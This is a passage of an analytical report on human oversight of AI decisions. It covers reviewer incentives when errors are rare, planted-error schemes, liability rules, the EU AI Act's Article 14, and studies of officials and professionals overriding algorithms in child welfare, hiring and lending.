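Yin and colleagues prove that any payment proportional to accuracy must grow at least as fast as 1/p as p falls. They also consider every other rule based on accuracy, including spot checks, bonuses for reaching a threshold and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. Under these rules, the expected payment to a reviewer who values every extra dollar equally is at least a constant times log(1/p). This lower bound also grows without limit, but much more slowly. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold, while log(1/p) only triples.

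The general result applies only to payment rules that must work at every error rate. A firm that knows its AI's error rate can instead reward batches that contain no errors. If p is 0.1%, it could pay 824 for each batch of 1,000 tasks with no errors. The reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.5 and would have a 61% chance of earning the bonus, so expected pay would be 0.50 per task instead of 500. But the firm would have to find out whether each batch contained an error, which a hospital or benefits office often can't do in time.

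The model also assumes that pay can't fall below zero. A fine of 500 for each missed error would produce the same effort. The expected fine would be only 0.25 per task, but a reviewer would need a wage of 0.375 per task to cover the expected fines and the effort, and a single fine would wipe out the wages from 1,333 tasks. Few employees would accept those terms. The paradox is therefore most serious where employers learn about few of the errors and can't impose large fines, as in much review work.

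Some evidence suggests that people put in less effort when the AI is better. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people reduced their effort when they saw confident AI predictions. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI's recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately. The decline in catching dangerous commands during long coding sessions may have a similar cause, though fatigue could also explain it.

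Reviewers may also respond very differently to the same pay. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a tiny difference in the ability to check an AI's output can lead to sharply different behaviour.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm replace the AI's output with a wrong one on a randomly chosen share ρ of tasks, and pay the reviewer a bonus b for each planted error they correct. Ordinary test questions would work less well because the AI gets nearly all of them right, so a reviewer who accepts everything would pass.

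In the simple case above, the reviewer now chooses

e = ρb.

If the firm plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays 10 for each catch, effort is again 0.5, however rarely the AI itself errs. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.25 per task.

Planted errors make it affordable to pay reviewers to stay attentive, but real errors are still rare. The firm pays about 5 in bonuses for each real error caught when the AI's error rate is 10%, and about 526 when it is 0.1%. If a real error does less harm than the bonuses paid to catch it, full automation is cheaper. Wages and the cost of creating the planted errors would raise these figures.

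A bonus for catches could also increase false overrides, which the model leaves out. Reviewers can't earn much by guessing if they have to supply the right answer, but if they only approve or block, they could collect every bonus by blocking everything. With 19 ordinary tasks for every planted error, the firm would have to deduct at least 0.53 for each correct output a reviewer blocked to make this strategy unprofitable.

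The scheme also depends on reviewers not recognising the planted errors. If they think an ordinary task has a 4% rather than a 5% chance of being planted, their effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can recognise every planted error without effort, they have no reason to check anything else, and their test results will still look perfect.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a firm can plant errors by altering the AI's output or by reusing genuine past errors that reviewers corrected. Altered output may look unnatural. Past errors look more realistic, but they exclude the kinds of error that reviewers always miss, so the catch rate on planted errors could be much higher than on errors that weren't planted. Past errors may also come from an older version of the AI that failed in different ways.

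Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data, with simulated reviewers who followed the effort formula. It achieved the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 70% to 80% less money. It still outperformed them when the simulated reviewers partly recognised the planted errors or responded less to the bonus. The simulations show what the scheme could save if people behave roughly as the model assumes, but they don't test that assumption.

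In live systems, planting errors is safe only if software reliably stops them from taking effect. A coding tool can display a dangerous command without running it, as Anthropic did in its test. A hospital could add an old scan to a radiologist's list under an invented name, or intercept a planted prescription before it reaches the pharmacy, though a patient could receive the wrong drug if the interception failed. A car can't safely make a real steering error to test its driver, so driving tests would have to take place in a simulator, where drivers know they're being tested. Planted cases also take up time. Of every 200 scans a radiologist reads, ten would be planted.

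Referral avoids some of these problems because it concentrates real errors instead of adding artificial ones, but it still misses the AI's confident errors. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong on 1% of all 10,000 cases but on 12% of the 500 it referred. With pay per correct output, the reward needed for an effort of 0.5 falls from 50 to about 4. Firms can also make inspection faster and easier, as Cachon recommends in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

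### Bonuses for independent answers

People may also accept an AI's answer because working out their own takes effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model someone who earns γ for a correct answer, loses β for a wrong one, and spends effort worth λ when they solve a case themselves. This person accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ/(γ + β).

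If people earn 6 pence for a correct answer and lose nothing for a wrong one, and avoiding the effort of answering themselves is worth 1 penny to them, they will accept answers from an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are.

The researchers then tested whether bonuses could reduce this overreliance. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or classified the picture themselves. The researchers chose the pictures so that people did better than the AI on a third, worse on another third and about equally well on the rest.

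A baseline group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a fixed bonus of 3 pence if they had classified the picture themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, but their bonus was 6 pence and applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers accepted without trying to solve | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
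| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures finished, on average | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people rely less on the AI, but their effect on accuracy is doubtful. The paper reports the one-point differences in overall accuracy as highly significant, yet they are only about 0.1 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. On pictures where people do better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy by seven points, or 0.25 standard deviations, which could also easily be due to chance. People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly, so they got about 15 pictures right on average, compared with about 16 in the baseline group.

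Some people took the bonus without thinking independently. With the fixed bonus, participants chose to classify a picture themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the baseline group. Some must have honestly agreed with the AI, but several admitted doing it for the money. An employer that rewards visible signs of careful review, such as time spent on each case, could have the same problem.

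The targeted bonus wouldn't help much with rare, confident errors, because it applied only where the AI reported low confidence. It is better suited to motivating people who handle referred cases.

### Liability for missed errors

Liability works like a fine for missed errors, but the law can place it on different parties. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares making an AI's operator pay for harm with making its developer pay. In the paper's model, the operator, such as a doctor or an engineer, uses an AI's recommendation to decide whether to take a risky action. The operator can pay to check whether the AI relied on false information. If the decision causes harm, the operator's reputation suffers, whoever pays the compensation.

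A liable operator checks the AI's recommendation whenever the benefit to society exceeds the cost of checking. If the developer is liable instead, the operator may skip the check and rely on the developer to pay for any harm. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a successful decision is worth 4, a bad one does 20 of harm and costs the operator 4 in reputation, and a check costs 0.2. The model's formulas then imply that a liable operator checks favourable recommendations if the AI is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Below that range the operator doesn't act on them, and above it the operator acts on them without checking. With the same values, the operator never checks if the developer is liable.

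If the harm were ten times larger, a liable operator would check the AI unless it was right more than about 99.7% of the time. With the developer liable instead, the operator would start checking some recommendations if the possible damage to their own reputation rose from 4 to about 14.

In this model, developers have a reason to invest in accuracy only if they are liable, because operators can't see how much a developer has invested. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be better while the AI still needs checking, but developer liability becomes better once the AI is accurate enough to use without checks. A government that allows full automation would therefore have good reason to make the developer liable.

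A third rule would make the developer liable only if the operator had checked the AI's work. This encourages operators to check more than is worthwhile, and the checks may achieve nothing. If a court can confirm that operators checked but not what they found, an operator with little reputation to lose may discover that the AI was unreliable and go ahead anyway.

In the model, the operator is one person who both checks the AI and pays for mistakes. In a hospital or a software firm, the organisation often pays the compensation while an employee does the checking. The organisation then has a strong reason to want careful review but must still motivate its reviewers.

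### Professional duty and reputation

Many people work carefully for reasons other than a bonus. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not capture career prospects, relationships with colleagues or professional commitment. Knowledge at Wharton states that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but gives no evidence for this.

The Swedish breast-screening trial offers some evidence that professionals can stay attentive when looking for something rare. Fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer, and radiologists with AI support still found most of the cancers, though the AI's marks may have helped them. In the chest X-ray experiment, the chance of a $120 bonus did not make radiologists more accurate, which suggests that pay was not the main limit on their accuracy.

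Professional standing isn't always enough. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were professionals, and they put in less effort when the AI was better. De Chiara and colleagues mention a New York lawyer who filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented, despite the obvious risk to his career. Holstein and colleagues cite research finding that working with AI can weaken people's intrinsic motivation.

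Reputation motivates reviewers the same way a fine does, so the motivation weakens as errors become rarer. Suppose a completely thorough check takes a doctor $10 worth of effort. In the simple model, if the AI errs on 0.1% of cases, the doctor will catch half of the errors only if each missed one costs them $10,000 on average. A malpractice claim or a lost job could easily cost that much. But if only one missed error in 100 is ever traced to the doctor who approved the case, each traced error would have to cost them $1 million.

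Reviewers who feel a duty to each patient may keep checking even when concern for their reputation isn't enough to make them, because that duty doesn't depend on getting caught. Employers can't easily measure a sense of duty, but they can make missed errors more likely to be traced by recording who approved each decision and following up the outcomes. In these models, a higher fixed salary would not make reviewers more careful, because they receive it whether or not they check.

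## Legal duties of human oversight and how officials review algorithms

The law can require some human oversight where employers have little reason to pay for careful review. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk AI to let people understand, override and stop their systems. But it will require a person to check every decision only when AI is used to identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Evidence from a child-welfare agency suggests that officials can catch an algorithm's errors when they have information it lacks. In an experiment on hiring and lending, however, reviewers did not prevent discrimination.

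### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, and others because of what they do in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A developer can't avoid the rules by keeping a person in the loop. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) quotes draft guidelines stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

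The duty of human oversight is in Article 14, and the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, which the article calls automation bias;
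- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

How far each safeguard goes depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build some safeguards into the system and leave others to the organisation that uses it.

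A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, EU or national law can waive this requirement where it would be disproportionate.

Article 14 does not prescribe any of the five arrangements, and seems to permit all of them. It may even permit full automation:

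| Arrangement | How it fits Article 14 |
|---|---|
| Advice | The text expressly mentions systems that give people recommendations |
| Review | Overseers must be able to override or reverse an output |
| Monitoring | Overseers must be able to step in or stop the system |
| Human delegation | Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation |
| Referral | Fits if people can also monitor and override the cases the AI keeps |
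| Full automation | Not ruled out if people can monitor and stop the system, except for remote biometric identification |

The last row is the least certain because a court might decide that overseeing a system "effectively" requires examining individual cases. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

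The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits full automation more directly. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to cover most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A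 benefits office could therefore use an older algorithm for years before Article 14 covers it.

The European Commission has not yet published guidelines on how to comply with Article 14. Its draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies are writing a technical standard on human oversight. Developers who follow such standards can gain a legal presumption that they comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

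DIN, the German standards institute, published its draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in August and took comments until 7 October. The contents list names three kinds of oversight: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Intervention triggered by an alert resembles referral. The draft also has clauses on systems that act too fast for a person to intervene and on testing for automation bias.

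Such tests matter because the law doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily check whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but not that overseers will notice when to press it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives EU institutions more practical advice. It warns that human oversight is no "silver bullet" and recommends measuring how many errors overseers detect, limiting their workload, and planting simulated errors where this can't hurt anyone.

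The checklist also advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. That is sensible if people are constantly fixing its mistakes, but it is a poor rule for systems designed to refer cases to people. Such a system may refer many cases and still be working as planned, provided that it recognises its own limits. Most systems can't recognise their limits accurately, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025).

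### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches fail for the same reasons:

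1. People can't reliably do the oversight that the policies expect of them.
2. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes a flawed algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected.
3. When the algorithm does harm, agencies and vendors can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Some of his evidence for the first step concerns public officials. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

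Asking people to override algorithms more often would not help. Under European and British guidance, an algorithm's decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with it too often. But a high rate of agreement may only mean that errors are rare, as with approvals of a coding agent's actions. Green argues that an agency that trusts its algorithm only when people regularly overrule it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

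In one case, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, since a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

A reviewer can do little for a very inaccurate system, such as Detroit's face recognition, which the city's police chief said was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, 96 of every 100 matches are false and four are true. A reviewer who rejected 91% of false matches and accepted two-thirds of true ones, roughly the best performance that Edakoth and colleagues measured, would confirm about nine false matches and three true ones, so three-quarters of the confirmed matches would still be wrong.

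If two reviewers had to agree, as Article 14 requires, they would confirm about one false match and two true ones. That is a large improvement, but it assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, and reviewers often misjudge the same faces. EU or national law can also waive the rule for the police, which is unfortunate because police mistakes can lead to wrongful arrests.

### Proof before deployment

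Green does not conclude that governments should simply remove the reviewers. He proposes that an agency publish a written justification before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. Some uses, such as face recognition by the police, should be off limits however accurate they become. For the rest, the right role for the algorithm depends on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision depends on individual circumstances:

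| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

In the two conflicting cells, top left and bottom right, an algorithm may assist people if rigorous research shows that it helps. The agency would have to test the algorithm together with people, first lay people and then practitioners, and keep monitoring both after deployment. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan.

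This would be a stronger safeguard than Article 14, which requires developers to make oversight possible but does not require anyone to show that it works. Testing for automation bias, as in the draft standard, would be a step toward what Green proposes.

Tests before deployment have limits too, since they usually contain more errors than real work does. Delaying a system also does harm if current decisions are worse than the system's would be. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants, so an agency should compare a proposed system with its present decisions rather than with perfect ones.

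### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

Green's first step is too strong, because some officials have caught an algorithm's errors in real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse.

In August 2016 the county gave workers a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. The score estimated the risk that the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report. The tool labelled the reports with the highest risk of removal as mandatory investigations, but workers could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

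The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros in place of facts about a family's past, such as earlier contact with public services, so some scores were wrong. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the workers' decisions. They analysed 11,802 reports in which workers had a choice, from before and after the tool was introduced.

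| Reports | Share that workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| Should have had the mandatory label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had the mandatory label, after its introduction | 71% |
| Displayed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Displayed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

The first two rows show that call workers used the tool, but they did not follow it blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers then offered services to more than half of the families investigated in the first group and 15% of those in the second. This suggests that the call workers had picked out families who needed help.

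They were much worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that mistakenly displayed the mandatory label, only nine percentage points below the rate for all reports with that label. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from overriding the label, and they may have thought an unnecessary investigation was safer than missing a case of abuse.

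Workers could catch errors because they had information the algorithm lacked. They heard the call and could look up the correct family records that the glitch had hidden from the tool. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study had a similar advantage when they could read a patient's history.

The study is good evidence against letting that tool decide alone, but weaker evidence about algorithms that work as intended. The errors came from missing data, so anyone with the correct records could notice them. An error of prediction, where the data are right but the family is unusual, may not show up in the records. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. Because the study took place soon after the tool was introduced, it can't show whether workers who have never decided without a score would do as well.

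### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on reviewers who had no extra information. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan.

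The applicants were 528 people who had already added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, which was all the information the AI used.

| | No AI | "Fair" AI | "Generic" AI |
|---|---|---|---|
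| Participants | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| How the AI treated gender and nationality | – | Ignored both | Strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans |
| Gender bias in people's choices | Towards women | None | Towards men |
| Nationality bias in people's choices | Towards Germans | Towards Germans | Towards Germans |

The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as much as others followed the fair AI's, so their choices reflected the generic AI's bias. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the bias towards Germans.

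Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than if they had ignored the AI. Most would have earned significantly more by always following it. They overrode it partly to act on their own discriminatory preferences, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants from their own country.

Because participants followed the generic AI's advice only loosely, their decisions probably discriminated less than full automation would have. This only weakly supports human involvement, because they departed from good advice as well as bad. In follow-up interviews, some participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

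People can also follow a biased AI much more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) tested how racially biased AI recommendations affect résumé screening. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose equally qualified white and non-white applicants at equal rates with no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was severely biased, they chose the candidates it favored about 90% of the time.

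Discrimination is hard to catch one case at a time. If a man and a woman are equally qualified, choosing either one isn't wrong by itself. Suppose an AI picks the man in 70% of such pairs. Someone who reviews 12 pairs will see it pick about eight men, but an unbiased AI would pick eight or more about one time in five. Over 1,000 pairs, it would pick about 700 men, a result that would be practically impossible if the AI were unbiased.

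An employer that wants to prevent discrimination should therefore give reviewers the power to override the AI's choices and also check those choices in bulk. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre's EU Policy Lab, similarly recommends shifting from individual oversight to a system that addresses both human and AI biases.

### A person who answers for the decision

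Accountability is one reason for human oversight that has little to do with the number of errors. If an agency wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, a person should have to explain why, and someone with the power to prevent a repeat should have to act.

Adding a human reviewer can make it harder to hold the organisations behind an automated system responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the person protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

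Green describes who was blamed after Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false face recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Those two could have investigated more carefully, but police leaders had chosen to use a system that was nearly always wrong. The operator in the Tempe crash also took much of the blame, though Uber had decided to have her watch the road alone.

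Reviewers deserve blame only if they had the information, time and authority to decide differently. An official who must approve 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Blaming that official would do little to prevent the next error, because the cause is the workload. The EDPS checklist recommends looking for the root cause of a failure rather than a scapegoat.

Accountability therefore does not require case-by-case review. The head of an agency can answer for the choice of algorithm, its confidence cut-off and the number of staff, and a log can record what happened in each case. Liability rules can also make the developer or the agency pay. But when a decision depends on a person's individual circumstances, as a prison sentence does, an official should make the decision and give reasons for it rather than just approve an algorithm's answer.

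### A chance to contest the decision

People affected by an automated decision may also want someone to hear their side. Article 14 gives powers to overseers but not to these people. The GDPR and many similar laws let people ask for human intervention after certain automated decisions, and the EDPS checklist calls for appeals that are accessible and easy to use.

Green doubts that appeals offer much protection. The person harmed has to start the process, many people don't know how or can't afford to, and a remedy may come too late. Let a be the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, r the share of those errors that the appeal corrects, and d the catch rate of officials who check every decision in advance. Appeals correct more errors only if

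a × r > d.

Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses benefits to 500 people. If 20% of them appeal and officials correct 80% of those errors, 80 people get their benefits. If officials instead checked every refusal before it took effect and caught half of the errors, 250 people would get them. Appeals would correct more errors than these checks only if the appeal rate exceeded 62.5%.

Green also argues that people are bad at judging when to override an algorithm, whether before or after the decision. This objection seems weaker for appeals. Someone who appeals can supply a missing payslip or explain an unusual family situation, so the official gets the kind of extra information that helped the call workers in Allegheny County.

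Appeals work only for people who know that something has gone wrong. A child whose report the hotline wrongly dismisses will not appeal, and neither will a patient whose tumour the software missed. Catching those errors requires advance checks or random audits. Appeals are also a poor remedy for irreversible harm, such as a night in jail.

When an agency refuses a benefit, easy appeals may be enough if it keeps paying until it has heard the case. If it can't, having an official check each refusal before it takes effect would protect applicants better. Approvals could still be automatic.

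### The power to stop a system

A faulty algorithm can repeat the same mistake in every office on the same day, while a careless official's mistakes affect only one caseload. Article 14 therefore requires a way to halt the system. The EDPS checklist goes further and recommends that operators be free to pause a whole system when they suspect a widespread fault, without risking reprisals from their employer.

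Someone still has to notice the fault. In Allegheny County, call workers corrected many individual scores, but nothing in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study suggests that they recognised the glitch behind the errors. The researchers think workers might have done so if the tool had displayed the data it used. An analyst looking at all the decisions together might also have asked why workers were investigating around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores.

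Suppose a fault causes errors in 10% of cases and reviewers catch half of them. A reviewer who handles 20 cases a week will catch about one error, and may take it for an isolated mistake. An analyst who combines the records of 50 reviewers will see about 50 corrections in the same week.

Reviewers can find a fault this common without checking every case. By the earlier formula, about 60 random audits would give a 95% chance of catching at least one affected case. That many audits would miss rarer faults, but those are also less urgent to stop.

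A stop button is useful only if the system can be stopped safely. A self-driving car can pull over, but a benefits office that switches off its algorithm also stops paying people who depend on the money, unless officials can take over. Officials may lose that ability if they never decide cases themselves. The EDPS checklist recommends regularly testing how well operators decide without the system. An agency could go further and have officials decide a small random share of cases unaided, which would keep them in practice and show how their decisions compare with the algorithm's.
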